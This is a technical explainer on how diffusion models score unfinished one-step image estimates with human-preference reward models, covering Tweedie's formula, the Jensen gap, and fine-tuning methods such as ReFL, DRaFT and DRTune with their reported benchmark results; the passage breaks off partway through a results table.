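# Scoring unfinished images with reward models in diffusion training and sampling

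## How a reward model can score an image that is not finished

Diffusion models are neural networks that make images by removing noise. Sampling starts from random noise, which the network turns into a picture that fits a text prompt over a few dozen to a thousand steps. A reward model is a separate network that takes a finished picture, usually with its prompt, and returns a score meant to predict how much people would like the picture. Developers use these scores to tune a diffusion model toward pictures people prefer, to steer it while it runs, or to choose among several results.

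A reward model needs an image to score, but a diffusion model produces one only after its last step, when all the computation is done. At each earlier step, the diffusion model can estimate the finished image directly. Many methods give that estimate to the reward model and treat the result as the finished image's score. They can then drop a bad candidate partway through or find out which steps helped. However, the estimate is often blurry, and most reward models were trained on sharp, complete images.

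### Adding noise and removing it

Training begins with the easy direction. Take a real image x0, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

x_t = α_t x0 + σ_t ε

Here t is the noise level and x_t is the noisy state. At t = 0 the image is intact (α is 1 and σ is 0). As t grows, α shrinks and σ grows until x_t is almost pure noise. In the standard version, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), α_t² + σ_t² = 1 at every t. A network ε_θ estimates the added noise from x_t and t. Training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise ε.

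Generation reverses the noising process. The sampler starts with pure noise and uses the network's noise estimate to compute a provisional clean image. It then moves to a slightly less noisy state, which is a weighted mix of the current state and the provisional image plus a little fresh noise, and repeats. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical DDPM count at 1,000 steps and describes the early steps as setting the global structure and the later ones as adding detail. If a sampler leaves out the fresh noise, as some do, the state at any step already determines the finished image, even though nobody can yet see that image by looking at the state.

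Most large image generators work on a compressed version of the image. An encoder turns the image into a latent, a much smaller array of numbers. Noise is added to and removed from the latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. For such a model, x0 means a clean latent, which must be decoded before a reward model that expects pixels can score it. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) does this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, estimating the clean latent, decoding it and scoring the resulting image.

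Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a variant called flow matching. It mixes image and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t) x0 + t ε, and the network predicts the velocity ε − x0, the direction from image to noise. Lai and colleagues show that any schedule of α and σ becomes this straight line if you divide the state by α_t + σ_t and relabel the noise level as σ_t / (α_t + σ_t). The statements about DDPM below therefore also apply to flow matching.

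### The one-step estimate

Solving the mixing formula for the image gives x0 = (x_t − σ_t ε) / α_t. During sampling nobody knows ε, but the network has an estimate of it, so put that in:

x̂0 = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t, t)) / α_t

This is the one-step estimate. It uses one network call, which the sampler makes anyway, so the only extra computation is decoding and scoring. With a flow-matching network v_θ, the same estimate is x̂0 = x_t − t v_θ(x_t, t).

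Many different clean images, each with different noise, could have produced the same x_t, and x_t alone does not determine which one did. The network is trained with a squared-error loss, and the output with the lowest expected squared error is the mean. A perfectly trained network therefore returns the average noise given x_t, and x̂0 is the average clean image given x_t, written E[x0|x_t], with each possible image weighted by its probability given x_t.

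Statisticians had this result long before anyone built a diffusion model. It goes by the name of Tweedie's formula:

E[x0|x_t] = (x_t + σ_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / α_t

The term ∇ log p_t(x_t) is the direction in which noisy states become more probable. The diffusion literature calls it "the score", which is unrelated to a reward score. To prove the formula, write the density p_t(x_t) as an integral, over clean images x0, of each image's probability times a Gaussian centred on α_t x0. Differentiating the Gaussian multiplies it by −(x_t − α_t x0)/σ_t². Dividing by p_t then turns the integral into an average over the possible x0, so ∇ log p_t(x_t) = −(x_t − α_t E[x0|x_t])/σ_t², and solving for E[x0|x_t] gives the formula. Lai and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Efron for it, while Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, trace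 it to Miyasawa in 1961.

An average of sharp images is usually blurry. If x_t is compatible with a dog facing left and a dog facing right, the estimate x̂0 shows both dogs faintly, one on top of the other. The estimate is worst at the highest noise levels, where scoring saves the most computation, because x_t contains almost no information about the image and x̂0 is close to the average of everything that fits the prompt. Near t = 0, only one image is still plausible, and x̂0 is nearly identical to it.

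### What reward models learn from

Reward models for images learn mostly from people choosing between pictures. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where users typed prompts and picked which of the resulting images they preferred. Each record holds a prompt, two images and the user's choice. Users could also declare a tie, according to *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which reuses the data. Kirstain and colleagues used these records to train PickScore, which starts from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image and a text match.

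Other teams paid annotators. *ImageReward* (2023) had people rate and rank generated images, and trained a reward model of the same name on about 137,000 choices over 9,000 prompts. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which introduced the model HPSv2, collected 798,000 choices. Most of them come from the training set, which has 107,515 groups of four images, each ranked by one annotator. Each ranking gives six pairwise comparisons, for a total of 645,090.

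The usual way to learn scores from people's choices uses only the difference between two scores. If two images score r1 and r2, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))), and training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices. Adding 5 to every score would not change the predictions, so such a score has no natural zero and means little without another to compare it with. Goyal and colleagues describe another common reward model, the LAION aesthetic predictor, as a small network on top of CLIP that learned instead from 176,000 ratings on a scale of 1 to 10.

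Reward models make many mistakes even on finished images. *DPOK* (2023) measured how often ImageReward gives the higher score to the image that people preferred. It did so 86% of the time for simple prompts about colour and 74% for prompts about counting, but only 65% on 6,399 pairs from complex, user-written prompts, where chance is 50%. An early score that perfectly predicted the final ImageReward score would still repeat all of these errors.

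The reward models' training images are all complete. *Human Preference Score v2* used the outputs of nine generators plus real photographs. *HPSv3* (2025) found that range too narrow and added 57,759 high-quality photographs, images from current leading generators, and 331,955 images by users of the commercial generator Midjourney. These additions extend the range toward better pictures, not toward unfinished ones such as two half-dogs on top of each other.

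### A world with two images

Ideally, an early score would equal the expected final reward, E[r(x0)|x_t], which is the average score of all the finished images that could follow from the current noisy state. The early score is instead r(x̂0), the score of the average of those images. A minimal example shows how much the two scores can differ.

Suppose an "image" is a single number, either +1 or −1 with equal chance. Set α² = σ² = 0.5, so that α = σ = 0.707, and let the reward be x². Both finished images then score 1, and the expected final reward is 1 whatever the noisy state. Now take the state x_t = 0.354. If the clean value was +1, the noise must have been −0.5; if it was −1, the noise must have been 1.5. Small noise is more probable than large noise, and Bayes' rule gives +1 a probability of 0.731. The average noise is 0.731 × (−0.5) + 0.269 × 1.5 = 0.038, and the estimate is

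x̂0 = (0.354 − 0.707 × 0.038) / 0.707 = 0.462

The estimate for this toy world is tanh(α x_t / σ²), which here is tanh(0.5) = 0.462. The early score is 0.462² = 0.21. Every finished image that can follow scores 1, so the early score is 0.79 too low, even though the denoiser is perfect and the reward is exactly right on both of the images that exist in this world.

The difference between the score of the average and the average of the scores is the Jensen gap, after the inequality that governs its sign. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *One Step Further with Monte-Carlo Sampler to Guide Diffusion Better*, prove an upper bound on its size:

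gap ≤ (L/2) · Tr Cov[x0|x_t]

The trace of the covariance is the variance of the possible clean images, summed over all pixels or latent values. L measures how fast the reward's gradient can change. The bound comes from expanding r around the average image. The constant term is the early score. The linear term averages to zero because deviations from an average do. The remainder is at most L/2 times the squared distance from the average image, and the mean of that squared distance is the trace.

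In the toy world, the bound equals the gap. The second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere, so L/2 = 1, and the variance of a variable that is ±1 with mean 0.462 is 1 − 0.462² = 0.79, so the bound and the gap are both 0.79. A linear reward has no curvature and therefore no gap. With r = x, the early score and the expected final reward are both 0.462. Ren and colleagues state that the gap vanishes only for linear rewards (a weighted sum of the inputs, possibly plus a constant), which is correct if the gap must vanish for every possible distribution of images. No serious measure of image quality is a weighted sum of pixels. With the reward −x², the error changes sign. The early score is −0.21 and the expected final reward is −1, so the early score is too high. A trained reward network presumably curves upward in some directions and downward in others, so blurry estimates do not always score too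 low.

The gap also closes quickly as noise is removed. For a state that descends from +1 and whose noise happened to be zero, the early score is 0.01 at α² = 0.1, 0.58 at α² = 0.5, 0.96 at α² = 0.7, and 1.00 to two decimals at α² = 0.9. Lai and colleagues, discussing guidance, make the general point that replacing the whole range of possible images with one estimate is justified when that range is tightly concentrated around its mean. Real images have many details that remain undetermined at moderate noise, and how much these matter depends on whether they affect the reward. The bound helps little there because it adds up the variance of every pixel, including those that don't affect the reward.

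Besides the reward's curvature, distribution shift is a problem, because unfinished images are unlike the finished ones the reward model was trained on. If the finished images are +1 and −1, for example, the rewards x² and 2 − x² both give each of them a score of 1, but at 0.462 one gives 0.21 and the other 1.79. Training on finished images doesn't determine the score in between, so whatever a network returns there is a by-product of its architecture and training run. With a learned reward, this error is hard to separate from the Jensen gap because both affect the same score. If a blurry dog scores low, the reward model may be correctly scoring the blur as a poor picture, which is the Jensen gap, or it may be returning something close to arbitrary. One solution is to train the scorer on noisy inputs, as researchers did with the classifiers that steered early diffusion models. Lai and colleagues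 list the drawbacks: such a classifier must be trained at all noise levels, must take the current level into account, and works poorly when the input is mostly noise.

The denoiser also introduces error, because a real network does not return the exact average image. Ren and colleagues bound the resulting error in the score by K times the distance between x̂0 and the true average, where K is the fastest rate at which the reward can change. For a network that predicts noise, the formula for x̂0 multiplies any error in the noise estimate by σ_t/α_t, which is 1 in the toy example but about 10 when α² = 0.01. In flow matching, the multiplier on a velocity error is t, which never exceeds 1.

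Samplers that add no fresh noise take each state x_t to a single finished image, but x̂0 is still the average over all the images compatible with x_t. Even with a linear reward, the early score therefore matches the average final score over those images, not the score of the image the sampler will produce. In the toy world, such a sampler takes every positive state to +1. With the linear reward r = x, the state 0.354 has an early score of 0.462 but a final score of 1.

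### Wrong value, wrong order, wrong direction

The harm an early score does depends on the kind of error as well as its size. A level error is a wrong value, such as a score of 0.21 that should have been 1. It often does no damage, because if every candidate at the same noise level scores 0.79 too low, the best candidate still scores highest. It matters when a method compares scores across noise levels. In the sequence above, the early score climbs from 0.01 to 1.00 while the expected final reward stays at 1, so a method that credited each step with the rise in score would reward the removal of blur.

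A ranking error puts candidates in the wrong order. If the toy reward is changed slightly to x² − 0.1x, −1 becomes a little better than +1. A state at x_t = 0 is equally likely to end at either value and has an expected final reward of 1. A state at 0.354 is more likely to end at +1, the worse image, and has an expected final reward of 0.95. Their early scores are 0 and 0.17, so the worse candidate ranks first. This happens because the gap between expected reward and early score is larger for the state whose outcome is less certain. An early score of this shape therefore favours candidates whose outcome is more certain, whichever image they are likely to become.

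A gradient error means that the gradient of the early score points in the wrong direction for improving the final score. In the earlier example with reward x², every finished image scores 1, so no change to the noisy state can help and the correct gradient is zero. But the gradient of the early score at x_t = 0.354 is 1.03, which pushes the state toward larger values without improving the final score.

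Ren and colleagues took a diffusion model that writes Chinese characters in a given person's handwriting and steered it with the gradient of a classifier that recognises only which character it is. Without steering, a separate classifier recognised the intended writing style 90% of the time. With the plain gradient through x̂0 at a guidance scale of 0.1, character accuracy rose from 83% to nearly 100%, but style accuracy fell to 53%. They then drew three possible next states, computed the one-step estimate for each, and differentiated the average of the three scores. With this method, style accuracy was 88% and character accuracy was just as high, so most of the earlier loss in style accuracy came from the quality of the gradient rather than from steering itself. The experiment does not show which source of error was responsible, because using states one step closer to the finished image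 reduces all of them at once. The theory behind the method also compares upper bounds on the errors, and a lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower error.

### Three uses for an early score

The most ambitious use of the early score is to train the generator. The score is the training objective, and its gradient passes back through the decoder and the one-step estimate to the generator's weights. ReFL, a fine-tuning method from *ImageReward*, does this with nearly finished images. Training takes a lot of compute once, and sampling is then as fast as before. But any systematic error in the gradient carries over into the weights, and the generator can learn to raise the score without making better images, which is known as reward hacking.

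The same gradient can also steer a single sampling run without training the model. At each step, the sampler nudges the noisy state in the direction that raises r(x̂0). Each nudge requires a backward pass through the denoiser, which Lai and colleagues describe as a substantial overhead. A reward model trained on clean images may also supply adversarial gradients, which raise the score through changes no person would notice or want.

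Selection needs no gradients, so it works even for rewards that have none, such as how well an image compresses. The sampler carries several candidates, scores their one-step estimates and continues with the best ones, but it can only choose among images the generator produces. Goyal and colleagues tested selection with and without gradient nudges on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the LAION aesthetic predictor. Repeated selection among 4 candidates raised the average score by 8% and took about 22 times as long as ordinary sampling. Selection among 40 raised it by 19% and took 180 times as long. Selection among 4 with gradient nudges raised it by 60% and took about 36 times as long. The nudges also moved the images much further from what the unguided model produces, with a measured distance of 3.24, compared with 1.36 for plain selection among 4. Goyal and colleagues argue that this is not reward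 hacking because the images still match their prompts equally well, but a generator can exploit an aesthetic predictor and still follow the prompt.

The two gradient methods need the early score to have the right slope, whereas selection only needs it to rank the candidates correctly near the top. Selection's mistakes are harder to notice, though, because the sampler never finishes the candidates it drops. Unless someone completes them later, there are no final scores to show that dropping them was wrong.

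## Training on the score of a nearly finished image (ReFL)

*ImageReward* introduced a reward model along with Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), the method with which developers began to train generators on the scores of the generators' own one-step estimates. When the team first released the reward model, the technology news site The Decoder reported that people could use it only to filter images they had already generated. Filtering works, but someone may have to generate dozens of images to get one good one, and must repeat the process for the next picture.

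ReFL passes the reward model's gradient back to the generator's weights. Methods for tuning language models on human feedback were unsuitable because they need the probability of a whole output, which a latent diffusion model does not supply. Steering the sampler with a classifier was also unsuitable because it normally requires one trained on noisy states, and annotators cannot say which of two noisy states they prefer.

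### One round of training

A round of ReFL with a 40-step sampler goes as follows. Here t is the number of steps left, so it decreases as the noise does.

1. Take a batch of real images with captions, compute the ordinary pre-training loss (the squared error of the noise estimate) and update the weights.
2. Take a prompt and a fresh sample of pure noise, and draw t at random from 1 to 10.
3. Run the sampler from step 40 down to step t + 1 without keeping the intermediate results that backpropagation would need.
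4. Call the network once on x_t, this time keeping those results, and compute the one-step estimate x̂0 from its output.
5. Decode x̂0 into an image and give it to the reward model with the prompt.
6. Turn the score into a loss, multiply it by λ = 0.001, backpropagate through the reward model, the decoder and the single network call, and update the weights again.

Step 3 makes ReFL a form of truncated backpropagation, since gradients pass through only one network call. The sampler still runs 30 to 39 steps before that call, so jumping to x̂0 saves at most nine of the 40 network calls. The larger saving is in memory, which has to hold the intermediate results of one call instead of all 40.

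The published loss is λ times ReLU of the score, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Minimising this loss as written would lower the score, so the formula must leave out a change of sign. *Hyper-SD* (2024), which adopted ReFL for a generator that needs only a few steps, writes the loss as the negative of the score. If the sign change goes inside the ReLU, an image whose score is past a threshold gives zero loss and does not affect the weights.

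Because training treats x_t as a constant, the weights θ influence the score only through the noise estimate in x̂0 = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ) / α_t. The chain rule then gives

∂r(x̂0)/∂θ = −(σ_t/α_t) · ∇r(x̂0)ᵀ · ∂ε_θ(x_t, t)/∂θ

The factor σ_t/α_t is 1 when α² = 0.5, 0.33 when α² = 0.9 and 0.1 when α² = 0.99. The same reward gradient therefore changes the weights less as the image nears completion.

ReFL and related methods need a reward with a gradient. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) lists this as one of their drawbacks, because it rules out pass-or-fail checks such as whether a detector finds the right objects or whether software can read the text in the image.

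### Why the last ten steps

The team chose this range after using ImageReward to score the one-step estimate at every point of a 40-step run. All the images scored low up to 15 completed steps. Between 15 and 30, good images began to stand out, but the scores did not yet reliably predict how each image would turn out. After 30 steps, with at most ten remaining, good and bad images were generally distinguishable.

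The published figure shows this for only one prompt, a landscape photograph with mountains, a small lake and fog, with several random seeds, which is weak evidence for a general threshold. Scores for a prompt that depends on small details, such as the number of fingers on a hand, might well settle later. An appendix plots a rank correlation against the share of steps completed, but the text does not discuss it, and only later work systematically measured how scores from early steps rank candidates. Later use has supported the range, though. *ImageReFL* (2025) reports that the trained step should be near the end of sampling, typically within the last ten of 40 steps.

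The uniformly low scores before step 15 are a level error, and they also carry almost no ranking information. The ranking improves after step 30, but ReFL uses the slope of the score, which can point in a useless direction even when the ranking is right. The observation is therefore good evidence for dropping bad candidates after step 30, but only indirect evidence for training at those steps.

ReFL draws the step at random because training on the last step alone proved very unstable and gave bad results, even though x̂0 is the finished image there and no early score is involved. *ImageReward* does not explain the instability. Part of the reason may be that the last call has little influence on the image, since σ_t/α_t is close to zero there, so a large gain in score takes a large change in the network's output. But training on the last step can work. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models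 on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) shows images from a version of Stable Diffusion tuned this way, with a method called DRaFT-1, and *CRAFT* (2026) recommends both DRaFT-1 and ReFL for large models because they are stable and need little memory. The failure therefore probably had something to do with ReFL's particular settings.

### What people thought of the images

The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with batches of 128, half real images for the pre-training loss and half prompts for ReFL. The images came from a set of 625,000 selected by aesthetic score, and the prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of user-written prompts. Annotators then ranked the outputs of several models for the same prompt. The ReFL model beat the original in 58.8% of comparisons on 466 real-user prompts and in 58.5% on 90 prompts that researchers had designed to be difficult.

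The same test included three methods that use the reward model only on finished images. Dataset filtering was the most successful. It generates several images per prompt, keeps the best and the worst, adds the words "Weird image." to the prompts of the worst, and fine-tunes on both. It beat the original model in 55.2% of comparisons on the real-user prompts. RAFT, which fine-tunes on the top-scoring tenth of 100,000 generated images, won 49.9% after one round and only 21.0% after three. Weighting the training loss by the reward won 39.5%.

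ReFL ranked first, but its lead over dataset filtering is small. When annotators compared the two directly, ReFL won about 52% of the comparisons. If each of the 466 prompts supplied one comparison, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, so 52% is indistinguishable from an even split. The evidence that ReFL improves on the original model is much better than the evidence that this improvement requires gradients through an unfinished image.

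A second evaluation compared ReFL with the filter it was meant to replace, which generates 64 finished images and keeps the one with the highest ImageReward score. The filtered image beat the original model's single image in 73.3% of comparisons and raised the average score from 0.11 to 1.34. The ReFL model, with one image per prompt, won 58.4% and averaged 0.61, so training captured about 41% of the filter's gain in score. Training with other reward models gave lower win rates, 56.9% with PickScore and 52.9% with HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2.

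All of these results depend on a reward model that often disagrees with people. ImageReward agrees with annotators 65.1% of the time on finished images, compared with 62.8% for PickScore and 54.8% for plain CLIP similarity. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because people disagree with each other. On a separate set of 778 pairs, two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time and two researchers 71.2%, so a reward model could hardly predict a single annotator's choices much better.

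An early score adds its own errors to ImageReward's. Suppose it ranks two candidates in the same order as the final score 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of ImageReward's. It then agrees with people on 0.9 × 65.1% + 0.1 × 34.9% = 62% of pairs. If it matches the final order 80% of the time, agreement falls to 59%. The actual drop is probably smaller, because an early score is most likely to reverse two candidates whose final scores are close, and ImageReward is least reliable on those pairs anyway.

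ReFL is nevertheless still used. *ImageReFL* describes it as one of the most effective ways to tune a generator on a reward, although *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* reports another method that trains about twice as fast. In August 2026, *CRAFT* used ReFL to train a flow-matching model to place particular people or objects in new pictures. The estimate x̂0 differs only in that it comes from the velocity formula.

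### The part of the gradient that ReFL leaves out

The weights affect the score of x̂0 in two ways. They determine the final network call, and they also determined the 30 to 39 calls that produced x_t. The complete derivative has a term for each:

dr/dθ = ∇r(x̂0)ᵀ · [∂x̂0/∂θ + J · ∂x_t/∂θ],  with J = ∂x̂0/∂x_t

ReFL treats x_t as a constant, which removes the second term and leaves only the first. The early steps therefore get no direct feedback from the reward. They still change, because all noise levels share the same weights, but the reward loss doesn't measure whether those changes are improvements.

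The matrix J, the Jacobian of the one-step estimate, also matters for the late steps that ReFL does train. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show this by rewriting ReFL and more than a dozen other methods in a common form. Their yardstick is a version of the original model in which images become more probable the higher their reward. To get there, the network's output at x_t should shift along the gradient of the expected final reward with respect to x_t. Nobody can compute that gradient exactly, so one family of methods uses the early score r(x̂0) in its place. By the chain rule, the gradient of the early score with respect to x_t is

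∇r(x̂0(x_t)) = Jᵀ · ∇_x̂0 r(x̂0)

VGG-Flow uses this whole expression. ReFL holds x_t constant, so its update has the identity matrix in place of J, up to a scale factor. It applies the reward's gradient with respect to the estimate to the network's output without changing the gradient's direction.

Differentiating Tweedie's formula shows what J would have done. For a perfectly trained network,

J = (α_t/σ_t²) · Cov[x0|x_t]

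The covariance is large along changes that turn one plausible finished image into another, and close to zero along changes that no plausible image contains. If x_t leaves open whether a dog faces left or right, J lets through a reward gradient that favours one direction. If the reward model gives higher scores to a faint pixel pattern that never occurs in real images, J removes the gradient toward that pattern, whereas the identity matrix lets both gradients through.

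The world with two images, +1 and −1, shows how much this can matter even at low noise. Let the reward be x² again, set α² = 0.9, and take the state x_t = 0.949, which comes from +1 when the noise is zero. The estimate and the early score are both 1.00, which is correct. The slope of the reward at the estimate is 2. J is below one millionth, because there is practically no doubt about which image this is, so the product of the slope and J is practically zero. That is the right answer, as before, since both images score 1. ReFL uses the slope of 2 without multiplying it by J, so it trains the network to output more than 1. An output of 1.1, which is not an image in this world, would score 1.21.

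So an early score can be accurate while its gradient leads away from real images. The pre-training updates counteract this by penalising any output other than the average clean image. *ImageReward* includes them to avoid rapid overfitting, which one would expect if nothing else kept the outputs close to real images. *Advantage Weighted Matching* likewise lists a higher risk of reward hacking as a drawback of following the reward's gradient directly.

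At high noise, the reward model's gradient also comes from a blurry estimate. Lee and colleagues describe the bias of methods that score the current one-step estimate as substantial at these noise levels. Many of the methods they compare give noisy steps less weight to limit the effect of this bias. ReFL's formula gives them more weight, since Lee and colleagues' measure of a step's influence on training works out to σ_t/(2α_t) for ReFL, which grows with the noise. ReFL avoids this problem only because it never trains at those steps.

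Training only on late steps has a drawback, because sampling determines a picture's content mostly at high noise. Related gradient methods also concentrated on late steps, and did well in tests that mainly rewarded attractive images. When Lee and colleagues used prompts where content also mattered, performance fell sharply. They then computed the reward gradient on the finished image instead of the one-step estimate, and gave the noisy steps more weight. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the reward rose substantially faster, with a competitive trade-off between reward and distance from the original model.

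The experiment did not test ReFL itself and made both changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The missing Jacobian cannot explain the improvement, because both ReFL and the new version omit it when applying the reward's gradient to the network's output. Including it would require passing the gradient back through every sampling step, which would take a lot of compute and might be unstable.

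## What early scoring saves (DRaFT and DRTune)

ReFL scores an unfinished image and sends the gradient back through a single network call. In 2023, two teams showed that gradient training needs neither shortcut. Their methods run the sampler to the end, score the finished image, and can send the gradient back through every step. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* introduces one of these methods, DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), and objects to steering a sampler with one-step estimates because, at high noise levels, the scorer receives "out-of-distribution blurry images". Training a scorer on noisy images would avoid this but rule out ready-made reward models. DRaFT avoids both problems by scoring only finished images.

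### The gradient of a whole sampling run

The first obstacle is memory. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the other method, AlignProp, reports that training a single denoising step of Stable Diffusion on one image takes about 20 GB of GPU memory, so a run of 50 steps would take about 1 TB. Both teams reduced this with the same two techniques. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In AlignProp, this cuts the number of trainable parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and the memory to about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Adding it brings the memory down to 15 GB but roughly doubles the processing per update.

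The second obstacle is the gradient itself. A sampling step without fresh noise has the form

x_{t−1} = a_t x_t + b_t ε_θ(x_t, t)

where a_t and b_t are fixed numbers and t again counts the steps left. On its way back through this step, the gradient gets multiplied by the matrix a_t I + b_t ∂ε_θ/∂x_t. A full run multiplies it by dozens of such matrices in a row. If each one stretched the gradient by 10%, it would grow 2.6-fold over 10 steps and 117-fold over 50. This is the exploding gradient problem, long familiar from recurrent neural networks.

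Full backpropagation caused problems for both AlignProp and DRaFT. AlignProp's generator collapsed within two passes through the training data and produced the same image for every prompt. In DRaFT, gradients grew with the number of steps they passed through. Clipping them to a very small maximum norm helped the 50-step version substantially, but it still performed worse than versions that backpropagated through fewer steps. The one-step version performed almost identically whether the maximum was 0.001 or 1,000.

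AlignProp backpropagates through a random number of steps between 0 and 50, because a fixed cut-off would bias training toward the late steps. DRaFT-K uses a fixed cut-off and backpropagates through only the last K steps. The table gives the HPSv2 scores that DRaFT reports after 10,000 updates of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the number of network calls each method makes per image.

| Method | Forward calls | Calls with a backward pass | HPSv2 score |
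|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | – | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-50 (full backpropagation) | 50 | 50 | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 50 | 30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 50 | 10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 50 | 5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 50 | 1 | 0.3467 |
| ReFL | 40.5 on average | 1 | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-LV | 52 | 3 | 0.3536 |

The versions that use less compute also learn better. DRaFT-1 improves on the untuned model more than twice as much as DRaFT-50 does, with one backward pass instead of 50.

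### ReFL on the last step is DRaFT-1

A sampler that adds no fresh noise computes its next state from the one-step estimate:

x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} x̂0 + σ_{t−1} ε_θ(x_t, t)

At the last step, t = 1, the new noise level is zero, so α_0 = 1 and σ_0 = 0, and the formula reduces to x_0 = x̂0. The finished image is therefore also a one-step estimate, made from the least noisy state. ReFL and DRaFT-1 differ only in how far from the end they make this estimate, so they would be identical if ReFL always made it at t = 1.

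In the DRaFT paper's experiment, ReFL predicted the final image in one jump from a random point in the last 20 of 50 sampling steps. Its score was 0.0040 lower than DRaFT-1's, a gap equal to about 5% of DRaFT-1's gain over the untuned model. Scoring unfinished images therefore did little harm at these noise levels, but the objection about blurry images concerned higher noise levels.

Training only the last step also changes the others, since all steps share the same weights. When the tuned weights were switched on partway through sampling, the images changed substantially only if those weights were active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps. Using them early in sampling also mattered, even though no gradient had come from those steps.

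The gradient from a single last step depends heavily on the noise in that run, so DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") averages over several gradients for each finished image. It adds a little noise to the image, x_1 = α_1 x_0 + σ_1 ε, removes it with one network call, scores the result, and adds the gradient to the original one. With two noised copies per image, training was about twice as fast as with DRaFT-1 for about 10% more compute.

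The team also tried to avoid the extra reward calculations by computing the reward's gradient once, on the finished image, and reusing it for the re-noised copies. Training became unstable, and the model did not learn effectively. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the reward's gradient differs between the finished image and its copies. If so, a reward model's gradient can change considerably between two nearly identical pictures.

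### Two savings

A ReFL update takes far less compute than a DRaFT-50 update, but early scoring accounts for little of the difference. If ReFL stops with t steps left in a 50-step run, it makes 51 − t network calls, counting the one that produces the estimate. With t drawn evenly from 1 to 20, it averages 40.5 calls, 19% fewer than the full 50. With ReFL's original settings, which stop in the last 10 of 40 steps, it averages 35.5 calls, 11% fewer than the full 40. Truncation, which DRaFT-1 also uses, cuts the backward passes from 50 to one.

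The two savings can be compared by counting a backward pass as two forward calls, a common rule of thumb. Full backpropagation with checkpointing then uses 50 calls to sample, 50 to recompute the intermediate results and the equivalent of 100 for the backward passes, or 200 in total. DRaFT-1 uses 52 and ReFL 42.5. Truncation thus saves the equivalent of 148 calls, and stopping early saves another 9.5, or 6% of the total saving. These figures exclude the decoder and the reward model, which ReFL and DRaFT-1 each run once per image.

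On the same scale, a DRaFT-LV update uses 58 units, 12% more than a DRaFT-1 update, which is consistent with the reported overhead of about 10%. If DRaFT-LV needs half as many updates, it would use 29 units to make the same progress as one DRaFT-1 update. Averaging over extra noise samples would then save more than twice as much as stopping early.

A larger saving in the same experiment came from leaving out classifier-free guidance. Most image generators use this technique, which calls the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. ReFL trains without it, which halves the number of calls. DRaFT tested ReFL with guidance added and found that the trained model performed about the same.

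### Reaching the early steps

The early steps largely determine a picture's content and layout. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw this for content when they switched off their tuned weights in different parts of the run. Training only the last few steps therefore has a drawback if the reward depends on content or layout. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents DRTune (Deep Reward Tuning), which trains early steps without the long chain of matrices.

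It does so with a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. DRTune applies it to the network's input:

x_{t−1} = a_t x_t + b_t ε_θ(sg(x_t), t) + c_t ε

Here sg is the stop-gradient and c_t ε is the fresh noise, if the sampler adds any. The gradient can now reach earlier steps only through a_t x_t, so each step multiplies it by the number a_t instead of a matrix. In a flow-matching model, a_t is 1, so the gradient reaches every step unchanged.

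Each update trains K evenly spaced steps with a random offset. With 50 steps and K = 5, these might be steps 7, 17, 27, 37 and 47. Wu and colleagues found that training converged faster with evenly spaced steps than with randomly chosen ones, and that the best K was about a tenth of the number of sampling steps. DRTune also stops sampling early, at a random late step, as ReFL does.

The stop-gradient also helped other methods. With it, AlignProp needed about half as many updates to reach a similar reward, and full DRaFT, which had failed to learn in this setting, began to work. Without it, the gradient grew rapidly with 15 or more steps.

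The drawback is that DRTune, like ReFL, ignores how a change at one step alters the network's output at later steps. *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much this omission lowers scores, using a method that trains two steps at a time and can scale the term connecting them. On the generator FLUX.1-dev, keeping 30% of the term gave a score of 0.4092 on HPS v2.1, a later version of HPSv2. Removing it gave 0.4064, so the term accounted for about 3% of the gain over the untuned model. Keeping all of it made the gradients too large and training worse.

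### Two hours on four GPUs

Wu and colleagues compared the methods at equal computing time. They used seven rewards and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for two hours on four A100 GPUs for each combination of method and reward, with the same batch size and learning rate. ReFL-10 stops somewhere in the last 10 of 50 steps, and ReFL-20 somewhere in the last 20.

| Method | HPS v2.1 ↑ | PickScore ↑ | Aesthetic score ↑ | CLIP score ↑ | Symmetry error ↓ | Compression error ↓ | Book detection ↓ |
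|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL-10 | 39.18 | 0.2488 | 9.585 | 0.3771 | 0.7512 | 0.0057 | 0.0029 |
| ReFL-20 | 39.43 | 0.2491 | 9.911 | 0.3844 | 0.7328 | 0.0043 | 0.0021 |
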